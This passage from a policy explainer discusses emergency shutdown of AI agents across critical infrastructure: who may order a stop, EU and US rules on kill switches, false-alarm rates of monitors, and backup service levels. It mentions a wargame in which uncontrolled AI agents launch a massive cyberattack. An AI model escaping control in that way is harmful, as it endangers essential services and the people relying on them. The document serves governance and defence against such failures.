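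| Minutes | Trained staff at the operator | An alarm and a second sign of trouble | The faulty system and those it has affected | A tested backup or manual work |
| Hours | The regulator for that sector | Matching reports from several operators | A fleet, a product or a connection between firms | Other suppliers, with emergency users first |
| Days | A minister, with prompt review by a court | Technical analysis from outside the company | A model or component used in several sectors | A plan that lists every essential user |

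US authorities already have some powers that could help stop a cascade. The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. The energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, though this power is for keeping systems running rather than shutting them down. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, but not until three weeks after a crash in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

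AI rules cover the design of shutdown switches more than who may order their use. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them interrupt operation with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed this requirement, which gives control of the button to the organisation using the system. The Act separately lets authorities restrict or withdraw dangerous products, but that process is too slow for most cascades. Bengio and colleagues report that a Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems, while Singapore's guidance recommends running kill switches separately from the agent. None of these rules specifies who would stop a failure spreading through several companies' agents.

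Officials may also hesitate if they don't know who caused a failure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack, which later turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. Participants preferred very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also thought the United States had no plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down. A government can disconnect an infected water network without knowing who is responsible, although it does need to know that before it retaliates. The law could therefore allow temporary disconnection on evidence that harm is spreading, whatever the cause.

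### False alarms and misuse

A switch that anyone can trigger easily will often stop healthy systems. If a monitor watches 1,000 agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of them each day, it will raise 365 false alarms a year. If dangerous faults occur only twice a year, more than 99% of alarms will be false.

Requiring a second, independent monitor to agree would cut false alarms to about one every three years, but it would also miss more real faults. If each monitor catches 90% of faults, both will catch the same fault only 81% of the time. A graduated response avoids some of this trade-off, since one alarm could slow an agent down and two could stop it. Whoever orders a stop should set a time for it to expire unless renewed, so that a mistaken order doesn't last for days.

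If delivery robots or power controls had a single national off-switch, an attacker with one stolen password could do as much damage as hundreds of separate attacks. Separate switches for each region or company limit that damage, and requiring two people to approve a large stop makes misuse harder. Attackers could also fake the evidence that triggers an automatic stop, which is another reason to use independent measurements. These safeguards all slow a legitimate stop, so they suit large, lasting shutdowns better than brief pauses of a single agent.

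### Keeping essential services running

Idle backups are expensive, and a company may never need the one it pays for. PCAST's main proposal would help decide how much backup is enough. Government agencies and industry would agree on a minimum level of each critical service, stated as a limit on how many people can be without it and for how long. PCAST calls this "bounded impact". A second measure, "bounded failure", would show how much damage any single failure could do and how well the system keeps it from spreading.

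For example, a water company that serves 50,000 people might have to ensure that no more than 10,000 go without water for more than two days. It would then need a way to restore supply to at least 40,000 people within two days, but not a duplicate of its whole network. A hospital group could pay for a backup that handles only emergencies, while routine appointments wait. If emergencies take 30% of normal capacity and cost is proportional to capacity, this backup would cost $3 million where a full one would cost $10 million.

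A limit based on the number of people affected can fail to protect those who need a service most. A household can manage without running water for a day, but a dialysis clinic can't. The goals would need separate, stricter limits for such users.

Goals set one sector at a time can also conflict. Suppose the electricity goal allows a four-day power cut, but the water company has only one day of fuel for its pumps. The water would be off for three days, which breaks the two-day limit even though the electricity company has met its goal. In *Recommendations with corresponding justifications to policy and regulatory decision-makers/institutions*, Wells and Laskey (2023) call for government support for public-private exercises on disasters that cascade across sectors. Such an exercise could reveal the fuel shortage before a real power cut.

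PCAST's plan also depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Companies would report their results and stress tests voluntarily at first, and the advisers did not want regulation to set specific targets, though they suggested seeking a law to make more of the results public. This approach avoids imposing one standard on very different companies, but it gives little protection if a company would rather not pay for a backup. A government could make the minimum level compulsory for the few services whose loss quickly endangers lives, and let companies choose how to meet it.
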